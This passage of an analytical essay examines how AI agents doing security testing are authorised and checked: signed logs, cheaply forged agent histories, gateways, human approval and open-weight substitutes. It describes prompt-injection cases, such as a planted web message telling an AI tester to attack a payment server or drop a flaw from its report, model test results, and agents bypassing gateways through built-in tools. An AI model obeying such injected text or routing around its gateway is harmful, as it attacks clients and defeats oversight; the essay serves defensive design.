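Liu and Yu also tested their software on 27,000 records with invalid links, and it rejected them all. That mainly shows the code performs its checks. They also prove that a thief with only the subcontractor's key would have to forge the firm's signature or break the hash function, which is stronger evidence.

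The co-signed graph adds little delay. In a test with a local language model, a task took 813 milliseconds on average, compared with 771 without any records. The signed list averaged 826, although it requires less work, so with only 30 tasks per format, much of the difference is probably noise. A bigger drawback is that an agent's delegation fails if its firm's signing service is offline or doesn't respond.

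The scheme also needs a registry that admits only genuine companies. Anyone who can register two companies of their own can supply both signatures.

### The delay before anchoring

Anchoring each entry separately would be slow and expensive, so operators usually anchor entries in batches. Until a batch is anchored, they can still change the entries in it. If the firm anchors on the hour and its agent attacks the wrong server at 14:10, the firm has 50 minutes to delete the entry and recompute the hashes after it. Racioppi admits this weakness and suggests anchoring more often or adding a second signer.

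A provider may want to confirm that a permission is anchored before it delivers an exploit. If anchors are hourly, waiting for the next one would delay honest testers by 30 minutes on average. If the provider doesn't wait, it has to rely on an entry that the firm can still withdraw.

The agent could shorten the gap with little extra work by including the latest hash of its log in every exploit request, for the provider to store. Each request would then commit the firm to everything in its log up to that point. An agent that wanted to hide an attack would have to leave it out of the log from the start, because if it deleted the entry after the next request, the log would no longer match the hash the provider had stored.

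### A long history as a credential

In its April 2026 post about its own protocol, Chain of Consciousness, vibeagentmaking proposes that an agent's history should help to authorise it. The protocol records every action as a signed entry in a hash chain whose first entry names the organisation behind the agent. The operator regularly anchors the chain in a public timestamp record. Before writing an exploit, the model checks that the chain is unbroken, starts from an organisation the model recognises, and contains an entry permitting the request. The post's example is an agent with six months of continuous operation and thousands of entries.

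According to the post, faking a plausible history would require rewriting the public timestamp record, which would cost billions of dollars. This is a fair description of backdating, because someone who creates an agent in December can't get a timestamp from June without altering a record that many other people hold.

A forger who starts in June can have the agent log invented work every hour and anchor it on time, without altering any entries. Because timestamps prove only when entries existed, by December the forger has a six-month chain in which every hash and timestamp is genuine, although none of the work took place.

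The post also says that nobody can transfer a chain to a different agent without breaking it. But whoever holds the signing key can add the next entry. A seller could build 100 histories and sell the keys, and the buyers could continue the chains with different software. Hashes alone do not prevent such sales, though keeping the key in attested hardware would make them harder.

### What 1,000 false histories would cost

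vibeagentmaking concedes that an attacker with an organisation's signing key can create many agents cheaply, but says that requiring a long history makes convincing ones more expensive. How much more depends on what an entry costs.

Suppose an attacker runs 1,000 fake agents, each of which adds one entry an hour for six months. Over those 4,380 hours, the agents produce about 4.4 million entries. Each hour's 1,000 entries fit into one Merkle tree with a single root, so the attacker needs only 4,380 timestamps. The proof for each entry takes ten hashes, or 320 bytes. The prices below are invented.

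| Item | Quantity | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented text, 200 tokens per entry | 876 million tokens | $0.50 per million | $438 |
| Shared timestamps | 4,380 | $0.01 each | $44 |
| Total | | | $482 |

Each false history costs about 48 cents. Even if these prices are too low by a factor of 100, each would cost $48. Shared timestamps wouldn't expose the agents, since honest firms can share them too. A thousand histories with the same hourly pattern might, but the attacker can vary the times and the text for almost nothing.

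The main obstacle is therefore the wait. Six months should deter a criminal who wants an exploit this week, and it stops someone from replacing a banned agent immediately. But a patient attacker needs to wait only once, because new agents can age while the existing stock is in use. If providers ban five agents a day, a stock of 1,000 lasts 200 days. If the attacker starts five new agents every day, the first will be six months old before the stock runs out.

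The attacker also needs an organisation that the provider recognises. In the earlier example, getting a sham testing firm approved cost $20,000. If each agent needs a separate firm, the history adds 48 cents to that cost. If one firm may have 1,000 agents, the approval costs $20 per agent. Either way, nearly all the protection comes from checking the organisation.

Research on false identities reached similar conclusions long before AI agents. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examined systems that test whether participants are separate by making each one use some computing resource. An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants. If the tests don't all happen at once, the attacker can reuse resources and pass as any number. Writing a log entry is an extremely weak test of this kind. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750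 events a second on one processor core in 2009, enough for hourly entries from 6.3 million agents. Douceur concluded that, in practice, only a trusted authority that vouches for identities can prevent the attack.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), asked how cooperation can survive when cheats can return under a new name. One answer is to treat every newcomer badly for a while, so that cheats lose more by starting again than they gain by cheating. This also harms honest newcomers, which is the social cost in the title. A six-month wait would burden every new testing firm in this way, but the 48 cents would be negligible to an attacker who can sell an exploit for $25,000.

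Histories are also harder to use for AI agents than for human traders, because a firm may replace the model inside its agent every few weeks. If the new version keeps the old history, that history describes the behaviour of different software. If each new version has to start again, honest firms that keep their agents up to date will never have a long history.

### Evidence that would cost more to fake

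A history is more convincing when other people had to give something up to create it. A provider could ask for receipts from past clients, but it should count only receipts from clients whose identity it has checked, because otherwise the 1,000 fake agents can sign receipts for one another. It should also limit how many agents one client can vouch for.

The provider's own records are also useful, because the applicant can't edit them. Another option is a deposit, similar to the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick consider as an alternative to mistreating newcomers. The prices are again invented.

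| Evidence for each agent | Cost of faking one | Cost for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Six months of hourly entries | $0.48 | $482 |
| Six months of paid model use at $500 a month | $3,000 | $3 million |
| A $5,000 deposit, lost after misuse | $5,000 | $5 million |
| Receipts from three checked clients, at $2,000 per sham client | $6,000 | $6 million |

These requirements would make a large stock of agents very expensive. Like government-signed identities, they are less effective against someone who needs only one, since $6,000 is still much less than $25,000. They would also shut out some new consultancies, which may have neither the money for a deposit nor three past clients.

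A long record is still useful for investigating a firm the provider already knows. The firm can't quietly revise what it logged in June after a complaint in December, and a false entry gives investigators a fixed statement to compare with the client's records.

### Permanent records and the right to deletion

A log that nobody can alter conflicts with laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people the right to have their data erased in many circumstances. A testing agent's log may contain the names of the firm's staff, or customer records that the agent saw on a server. Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks every link after it.

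The usual solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the contents of each entry, stores them beside the chain, and puts only their hash in the chain. To erase the data, the operator clears the encrypted contents and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still verifies and still shows what the gateway decided. Racioppi likewise replaces sensitive values with hashes.

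A hash can reveal the value it replaced if there are few possible values. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so someone with a fast graphics card could hash them all within seconds and look for a match. The operator should combine each value with a long random number before hashing it, and delete both the value and the random number when erasing the data.

Steele and colleagues point out that even then, a proof can reveal the size of the log. If a company kept a log only for notices of security breaches, anyone with the receipt for one notice could tell how many came before it.

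Erasure can also help someone hide misconduct. A dishonest tester could ask the firm to delete the entries about one evening before the client starts asking questions. The GDPR lets an organisation keep data that it needs for legal claims, but the firm has to realise in time that it will need the data. Crosby and Wallach offer a partial remedy. The operator labels entries in the tree, deletes only the kinds that everyone agreed on beforehand, and can prove that it deleted nothing else. The client and the firm could agree, for example, that contents can be deleted a year after the test.

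## Where the permission is checked

A record of an unauthorised attack helps investigators only after the damage is done. To prevent the attack, some component has to check the agent's action against the grant beforehand and be able to block the action. In the running case, this enforcement point could be the restricted model that writes the exploit, a gateway (ordinary software that requests or connections have to pass through) or the client's own servers.

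| | The model | A gateway | The client's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information it has | The whole conversation, including the description of the flaw | Signatures, addresses, times, the signed limits | The traffic that arrives |
| What it can block | Writing the exploit | Requests to the model, connections to addresses outside the grant | Actions on those servers |
| What defeats it | Text that misleads the model | A route around the gateway, a grant that is too broad | The exploit itself |

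For most agent tasks, the target is a good place to check permission. A bank can refuse a transfer however the agent requests it. Security testing is an exception, because an exploit works by getting past the target's own checks. A server outside the agreed range can't be relied on to refuse either, and its owner doesn't know that a test is going on. The model and the gateway therefore have to do most of the checking.

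### Asking the model to check

vibeagentmaking's proposal has the model check the agent's credential just before writing an exploit, so that the dangerous output never exists without permission. But a gateway run by the provider can check even earlier, before the request reaches the model.

A better argument for involving the model is that it can interpret the request. Suppose the signed fields name a web application at 203.0.113.20, but the description of the flaw is about a power station's control system. A gateway that only compares fields would pass the request, while the model might detect the mismatch.

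The main objection is that the model receives credentials and hostile text through the same channel. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) points out that a language model processes a user's instructions and a document's contents identically. An attacker who controls part of the text the model receives can insert a false credential, or a false report that a credential has passed its checks.

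A model also can't verify a signature by reading it. Verification takes thousands of exact multiplications of numbers with more than 70 digits, so ordinary code has to do it. If the model calls a program to verify the signature, the answer comes back as more text. Providers label which text came from a tool, but the model follows those labels only because it was trained to, and may not always do so.

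Developers train their models to be wary of claimed permissions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants Claude to behave. If an agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved the action. Claude should also check important approvals against other information, especially when the action is harmful or irreversible. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, gives text in tool results and attached files no authority by default.

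Some requests should fail whatever permission the user has. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to give real help towards a biological weapon even if the user is probably doing vaccine research, because the risk of helping an attacker is too high. Claude also shouldn't take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm just because someone asks.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to these intentions. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight scenarios adapted from a study in which researchers manipulated live agents. Each model faced each scenario five times and failed it if it made even one forbidden tool call. Fable 5 passed all eight scenarios, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed four, and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed three. A classifier for harmful content missed four of the eight attacks because the requests looked ordinary.

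The amount of surrounding text also mattered. Kodathala tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with a log that contained a hidden instruction to leak data. The model ignored the instruction when there were 500 tokens of surrounding text, but tried to follow it when there were 4,000 or more. These tests were small and Kodathala designed them, so the exact scores mean little, but they are a good reason for a provider not to rely on the model alone.

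### Knowledge locked behind a key

Researchers have also tried to build the check into a model's weights. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained models to use certain knowledge, such as medical information, only when the prompt contained a secret key. The model has learned to respond to a particular string, much as a backdoored model responds to its trigger, and doesn't verify a signature. The key is therefore a bearer token, and the provider can't replace it without further training.

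Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested such locks in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Further training on a few good examples often recovered the ability and sometimes unlocked others.

The lock is needed most against people who have downloaded or stolen the weights, because they can avoid any gateway. But they can also retrain the model to remove the lock, which makes it least useful against them. A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can prevent retraining, but it can also run a gateway, which is easier to inspect and update.

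### A check at every tool

Rajagopalan and Rao place a small checking program at each tool, data source and model that the agent uses. In the running case, a scan of one server would work like this:

1. The agent and each of its tools register and receive separate key pairs.
2. The agent signs the operation, its arguments (such as the server's address), the name of the policy that applies and a sequence number.
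3. The program at the scanning tool verifies the signature with the agent's registered public key and rejects any sequence number that isn't new.
4. The program confirms that nobody has substituted a different policy.
5. It combines the firm's rules with the tool's own rules and allows the call only if both permit it.
6. The tool runs and signs its result.

The agent can't override the check. If a web page persuades it to scan 203.0.113.40, it will produce a validly signed request, but the program will refuse the request because the address is outside the range. Signed results also let the firm enforce an order of work. For example, its rules could block every exploit until the backup tool has signed a statement that the client's backup is complete.

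The checks add less than a millisecond to a local tool call. An optional check by a language model adds 150 to 500 milliseconds and can make mistakes.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system stopped every attack in 174 test cases and blocked no legitimate calls. But they designed the tests themselves, and the 174 cases are 18 attack variants repeated across different agent frameworks and settings. Rajagopalan also works for MACAW Security, so an independent test would be more convincing.

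The paper's claim that an attacker would have to break the cryptography is too strong. By its own classification, the policy stops 10 of the 11 types of attack tested, and cryptography alone stops only one. An attacker can therefore succeed by finding something harmful that the policy allows. In one example, hidden instructions tell an agent to read a file of passwords. The policy prevents this by denying any file path that contains "credential", so it would need another rule to protect a password file called notes.txt.

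Lists of forbidden items often have such gaps. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews a study that used a model to look for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass. A list of permitted items, like the address range in the client's grant, is safer because the gateway refuses anything the list's author forgot.

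A missing policy can be just as dangerous. In Rajagopalan and Rao's design, an absent policy adds no restrictions, so if nobody writes rules for a new tool, only the firm's general rules restrict it. Kodathala's gateway refuses any tool that its policy doesn't mention. Refusing will annoy users more often, but it is the better default for a system that handles exploits.

### Checking which person is asking

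Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, also ties each tool call to a person:

1. The user's software signs every message with a secret key that it shares with the gateway. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time.
2. The gateway accepts the message if its timestamp is within five minutes of the gateway's clock, the signature matches and the nonce is new.
3. When the agent calls a tool, it has to quote the identifier of the latest accepted message.
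4. The gateway checks whether that user may use the tool, whether the arguments are within limits and whether there have been too many calls.
5. It returns its decision before the tool runs.

With the gateway in place, none of the 15 models got a forbidden call through. Kodathala accepts that this is unsurprising, since the policy denied those tools to everyone except the owner and the attacker wasn't the owner.

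A more informative test compared two versions of the gateway on nine attacks. The full gateway blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments blocked four. In the other five, an outsider requested something the owner was allowed to do, and the weaker version could not distinguish the outsider from the owner because it didn't check who was asking. Kodathala built both versions, modelling the weaker one on a rival design, so the result is better evidence for the value of checking identity than for how the two products compare.

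Kodathala also tested the gateway on AgentDojo, a benchmark built by other researchers, using two models and 20 pairs of banking tasks and attacks. Neither model completed an attack even without the gateway, so there was little to prevent. The gateway's rule allowing payments only to known payees did block seven calls that would have helped the attacker. The identity check blocked none of them, because the calls prompted by the hostile text were made in the user's own session.

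The same rule blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut both models' completion rate on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%. If that one payment caused the whole drop, there were only about five ordinary tasks, so the 80% is a rough estimate. Resistance inside the model also had a drawback, since Fable 5 completed none of the users' tasks while under attack, with or without the gateway.

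aiAuthZ would need changes for a long security test. A tool call has to follow a signed human message within a limited time, but the testing agent may work all night. The firm could lengthen that period, which would give an attacker more time too, or have the gateway rely on the client's 72-hour grant.

### Going around the gateway

Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in tools for commands, files and web access switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. A configuration check can warn about such tools, but two other remedies are stronger. The firm can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. It can also keep passwords and API keys on the gateway, which adds them to a request only after approving it. A tool that bypasses the gateway then has no passwords or keys to use.

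Where the checking program runs matters for the same reason. Rajagopalan and Rao normally run it inside the agent's own process and assume that an attacker can't alter that process's memory. They argue that the other end of a connection checks again, which helps only if the other end takes part in the scheme. Kodathala puts the gateway on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. That seems worth the trouble for an agent whose job is to run attack code. The client could ask for hardware attestation of the gateway if it doesn't trust the firm to run the right version.

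### Hostile instructions within the scope

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. Suppose an earlier intruder has left a message on one of the client's web pages, telling any AI tester to attack the payment server at 203.0.113.25 during business hours. The address and the technique fall within the grant, and the agent signs the request with its own key, so the provider and the gateway will both approve it.

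The message might instead tell the agent to leave a serious flaw out of its report. The agent wouldn't need to make any forbidden call, so the gateway would have nothing to block.

Narrower grants limit what an injection can achieve. The gateway can also track where information came from. Zhou and Zhang argue that a document may supply facts for a decision without having authority to approve anything. One system they survey, ToolFence, checks the source of sensitive values in a tool call. A gateway using this idea could accept a target that came from the client's grant but reject one copied from a web page. This would make the agent less useful, since part of a tester's job is to discover connected systems. As a compromise, the agent could report such systems and ask the client to add them to the grant.

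Calls that look harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. The agent may have permission to read customer records in order to show that a flaw exposes them, and separate permission to upload its report. A gateway that judges each call alone could let it upload the records. Tallam proposes that the gateway track the session and block transmissions to outsiders after the agent has read confidential data. The gateway could also pause the agent, narrow its permissions or refer the decision to a person. Tallam has tested the component that makes these decisions, but not a complete system against a live agent benchmark.

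### Borrowing an agent's authority

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. In Norm Hardy's original 1988 example, a compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory. A user told the compiler to write its output to the billing file in that directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing data.

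AI agents create many opportunities for this because they act for other people and accept requests in ordinary language. Suppose a junior employee of the testing firm is allowed to read reports but not to request exploits. If the employee asks the shared testing agent for an exploit and the agent signs the request with its own key, the provider will find nothing wrong.

Tallam's rule of overlapping permissions would block the request, because the employee is not allowed to request exploits. This works only if the employee appears in the delegation chain, so some software has to record who caused each call.

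aiAuthZ does this by giving each session to one user. The junior employee can't send messages in a manager's session. But if the employee leaves the request in a shared document, and the agent reads it while working for the manager, the agent may carry it out with the manager's authority. The confused deputy then becomes a case of prompt injection, and knowing who owns the session doesn't help.

### When the facts change after the check

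A correct approval can become wrong before the agent acts on it. Suppose the agent asks to connect to the client's server by name. The gateway looks up the name, gets 203.0.113.20 and approves. If the agent then looks up the name again and gets a different address, it connects to a server that the gateway never checked. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that identifies the actual target before deciding, then confirms that the operation reaches that target when the permission is used. A gateway can do the same by making the connection itself, using the address it checked. It should repeat the check if the server redirects the agent.

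Software sometimes acts before the check has finished. Rashidi confirmed two such flaws, both now fixed, in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The program asks users whether they trust a project before working on it. One flaw could let code in an untrusted project run before the user answered, and the other could let a malicious project steal data, including Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed.

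The gap can also last for hours. If the agent schedules an exploit for 02:00 and the client withdraws consent at midnight, a gateway that checked the grant only at scheduling will let the exploit run. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent may also continue after the main agent has changed its plan. The gateway should therefore check the grant again immediately before each action.

If the connection fails after the agent has sent an exploit, the agent may not know whether the exploit worked, and sending it again could crash the server. Marking the approval as used before the action starts prevents an automatic retry, but the agent will need a new approval if the first attempt never arrived.

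### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September, they offered another engineer a fake job and sent a coding test that contained malware.

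On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of systems used by two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals. They took 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to other currencies.

Press accounts of the report don't identify the tool or explain what permissions it had, so it would be premature to call this a prompt injection attack. The tool may have been a confused deputy, with access to the developers' systems that the hijacked engineer lacked. But the attackers may equally have used the engineer's normal permissions, or asked the tool for information and carried out the rest of the attack themselves.

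Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element in the hack. The other steps, including reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, needed no AI. Segal was not part of the investigation, but the published timeline supports his view.

The final check on withdrawals seems to have mattered more than the AI tool. In its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The attackers submitted unauthorised withdrawals from inside a trusted system, and the signing service evidently accepted them. A limit on the total value of withdrawals, enforced where the attackers couldn't change it, could have reduced the loss however they got in. Binance has since rebuilt systems and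 cancelled the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

### Asking a person to approve

The client could require a person to approve each exploit before the agent uses it. The gateway would hold the agent's call and show the approver the target, the technique and the command. As in the scheme that Blackburn and colleagues propose for payments, the approver would sign a hash of the exact action, and the gateway would run only a call that matches the hash.

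SUDP, another design that Zhou and Zhang survey, works in a similar way. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that the user approved, so the agent never has the credentials.

A signature that covers the exact action doesn't help if the approver misunderstands that action. In 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion from Bybit, another cryptocurrency exchange, using malicious code that redirected a transfer. The signatures on the redirected transfer were valid, but according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, Bybit's signers approved it without checking its full details on their hardware devices.

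The gateway should therefore build the approval screen from the values it will enforce, not from the agent's summary, which may be wrong or contain injected text. Even then, few people can judge 300 lines of exploit code in a minute. An approver can more realistically confirm the target, the time and the worst likely effect.

Frequent requests make careful review harder. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 tool calls during the 72-hour test. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them would take more than 11 hours, and the approver would probably start approving requests without reading them. If only 15 exploit attempts need approval, the approver can spend five minutes on each and finish in 75 minutes. An attacker who controls the agent could still hide a harmful request among dozens of routine ones, so the gateway should also limit how many approvals the agent can request.

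Rashidi's review includes a study of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. The study found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. The researchers suggest letting the agent make provisional changes that a person can inspect and undo. This would suit the firm's own files, but nobody can undo an exploit that has crashed a client's server. Exploits that could do this need approval in advance from someone who knows which of the client's servers can safely go down.

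## Misuse and substitutes that valid credentials do not stop

Careful approval protects a client from an agent's mistakes, but not from a tester or approver who means harm. Even if nobody could forge a signature or steal a key, and the gateway stopped every request outside the grant, authorised people could still misuse the model's output. Attackers could also look for similar help from a model without these checks.

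### What authorised people can still do

As in the earlier grant example, a dishonest tester can use an exploit for 203.0.113.20 to attack another company, and the provider's records will show only an ordinary request from an approved agent. If the tester also uses the exploit on the client's server, the firm's log will look right too. If the other company captures the attack code, the provider could compare it with the exploits it has delivered, provided it kept full copies and not just hashes. Even then, a tester who rewrote the code might avoid a match.

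In a case of collusion, an accomplice rents a server, installs the software that the intended victim uses, and signs a grant for a test as a pretext for developing an exploit. Ownership checks pass because the accomplice controls the server. The exploit usually works on every server with the same flaw, although the other owners have not agreed to a test. Collusion leaves more evidence than misuse by one person, because the grant permanently links the firm to the accomplice. A reviewer might also find it suspicious that a company with a single three-week-old server is paying for a security test.

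Coercion is much harder to detect. If a criminal threatens the client's manager into signing a grant, the signature is identical to a voluntary one. The signing software could offer a duress code, a second PIN that seems to work normally but alerts the provider. But the criminal may know about the code, and a frightened manager may not dare to use it. A government can use a court order instead of a threat, and may forbid the company to tell anyone.

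The simplest abuse is to pass on the exploit, which is a file that runs without a credential. If a tester photographs it on a screen, the photograph leaves no trace in the firm's logs.

| Abuse | What the records contain | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Using the exploit on another company | A normal request within the grant | Attack code that matches a delivered exploit |
| Testing an accomplice's server | A valid grant from the server's real owner | Links between the tester and the owner |
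| Signing under threat | A normal grant | A duress code, or the signer speaking up later |
| Passing on the exploit | The original request | A leaked copy that someone can trace |

### What the remedies cost honest testers

A grant for one server and one flaw limits a dishonest tester more than a grant for 16 servers does. But it also slows honest testers, who follow one weakness to the next. If a tester discovers six connected systems one after another, and the client takes four hours to approve each, the tester could spend 24 of the 72 hours waiting.

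Restricting the output would be more effective. The provider could run the exploit from its own machines and return only the result, so the tester would have no file to reuse. But testers would find it harder to adapt an attack, and the provider would take on the legal risk of attacking its customers' clients.

A cap on users limits how many people can misuse an approval. Red Team Access allows 75 users, and on its developer console Anthropic counts every administrator of the organisation towards that limit. If a firm exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the firm is back within the limit. A firm with 70 testers and six administrators who do no testing would be one over and would lose access, possibly in the middle of a job.

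Two-party approval forces a criminal to threaten or recruit two people. Suppose 1 in 200 testers would help with a crime. If software picks the second approver at random, a dishonest tester has a 0.5% chance of getting a willing one. If the tester can choose among 74 colleagues, there is a 31% chance that at least one is willing, though finding out which is risky. Random selection is therefore worth some inconvenience. But an honest second approver would still approve the exploit for 203.0.113.20, because nothing about the request is wrong. A second review also doubles the time spent on approvals, and a consultant who works alone has nobody to ask.

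Investigators need full copies of conversations to trace an exploit, but anyone who broke into the archive where they are retained could learn how to get into many companies' systems. Exempting conversations from retention removes that risk but makes it harder to catch a dishonest employee.

Liability deters people only if investigators have a fair chance of tracing them. Suppose a tester can sell an exploit for $25,000 and would lose $500,000 in earnings and penalties if caught. With a 2% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is $10,000, so the sale is still profitable on average. A 10% chance raises the expected loss to $50,000, which is more than the tester would make from the sale.

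The law could also hold providers responsible. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares access programmes with US banking law, which made banks liable for what criminal customers did with their money and did not accept wilful blindness as a defence. Similar rules would give providers a reason to watch approved users, but also to turn away any applicant who looked unusual. Anthropic already requires a testing firm to name a company officer who signs off on its work for clients. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees policy violations, so a mistake could leave an honest firm unable to finish a contract.

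Limits on what approved users may request also need enforcement. Helton joined Anthropic's programme in April 2026. The approval excluded ransomware, but Helton found that Claude would still write it. Anthropic has since reorganised the programme into its present tiers, and warns approved users that its filters may still block some permitted work.

### The cheapest other source

Even perfect access controls on one model have little value if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. They might use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or a copy distilled from the restricted model's answers. They might also steal the restricted model's weights or find a less careful provider.

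In the earlier example, getting a sham testing firm approved cost $20,000. If an open model can produce suitable exploits for $1,000 each, the sham firm is worthwhile only for a criminal who needs more than 20 exploits, or who needs one that the open model can't produce.

The $1,000 figure is realistic for some targets. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. With $1,000 of computing, the model worked out a flaw from the fixes and built an attack that could steal files and passwords from anyone who visited a web page. The experiments compromised six recent Firefox releases. Finding an unknown flaw should cost more, because a published fix gives an attacker a large clue.

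Open models have recently trailed closed ones at hacking by roughly half a year. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the lag of the newer GLM-5.3. On general ability, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

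The gap between models can be much larger on the hardest tasks than on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. It never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run code of its own choosing, while the best models achieved it 20 times on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models.

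The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap, because a model trained on another model's answers has few exploits to learn from if the original refuses to write them. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Kimi's developer, of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts. If this explanation is right, restricting a model's most dangerous answers also slows the progress of models distilled from it.

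It did not slow Moonshot for long. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot published the Kimi weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held, but the level of skill that anyone can download has risen. The model is also cheap to use, at about $42 per successful run according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

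Kimi K3.1 Pro reached this level even though Moonshot had tried to make it worse at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
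| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, which cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker who wanted a higher score could download DeepSeek's model instead, so one developer's restraint achieves little unless others follow. Removing the material may still have a more lasting effect than training a model to refuse, which AISI says people with the weights can often reverse easily. Someone who wanted to restore the missing skill would have to collect suitable material and pay to retrain a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters.

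Stolen weights would be the most complete substitute for authorised access, because the thief would have the restricted model itself without its gateway or logs. A state or a well-placed insider might manage the theft. A casual user could not steal such a model or afford the machines to run it, so they would depend on the thief publishing the weights or selling access.

Attackers can also avoid a credential check by using a less careful provider. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across public models. Wherever that cost is lower than the price of a false credential, it limits what the credential check can achieve.

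The strongest closed models are still worth restricting. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network, and restricting it limits access to an ability that no open model has yet shown. Restricting Mythos 5 achieves much less than it did in June. Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the hardest network in the institute's December comparison. Providers should relax their checks as substitutes catch up, because background checks for an ability anyone can download mainly burden honest people.

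### While older routes stay open

New checks take effect gradually, and attackers can use the old routes until the checks cover everyone. For example, Defense Access stops accepting API keys on 15 December. Until then, a thief who can steal a key does not need to attack the stronger login methods that will replace API keys.

Offering a fallback model can also undo a check. When Anthropic's filters blocked one of Helton's requests in April, the error message suggested switching to an older model if the refusals continued. Switching lets honest users keep working, and it is harmless if the older model is much less capable. But the provider should first test the older model with current agent software, which may let it do more than it could at its release.

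Emergency exceptions are harder to avoid because a hospital under attack can't wait two days for Defense Access. But if the provider lets anyone who reports an emergency skip the checks, attackers will make false reports. The provider could instead phone the hospital on a number it already holds, allow only defensive work such as analysing malware, and end the exception after 24 hours. Hospitals that haven't registered a number would still have to wait.

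If nine of ten equally capable providers demand credentials, a criminal can go to the tenth. A government could require checks from all of them, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models so far does not cover open models. Even a binding law would not recall weights people have already downloaded.

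Website owners have a similar problem with visiting agents. A site can give extra access to agents that present a signed credential, but it can't treat every other visitor as hostile while most honest visitors have no credential. A malicious agent can therefore avoid the check by presenting nothing. A bank's payment system can start refusing everyone without a credential much sooner than a newspaper's site can.

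A fixed closing date shortens the transition but cuts off customers who can't update their software in time. A provider could instead lower the old route's request limits each month. This gives those customers more time and makes the route less useful to resellers, but a thief who needs only one exploit can still use it until it closes.

### What a few months' delay is worth

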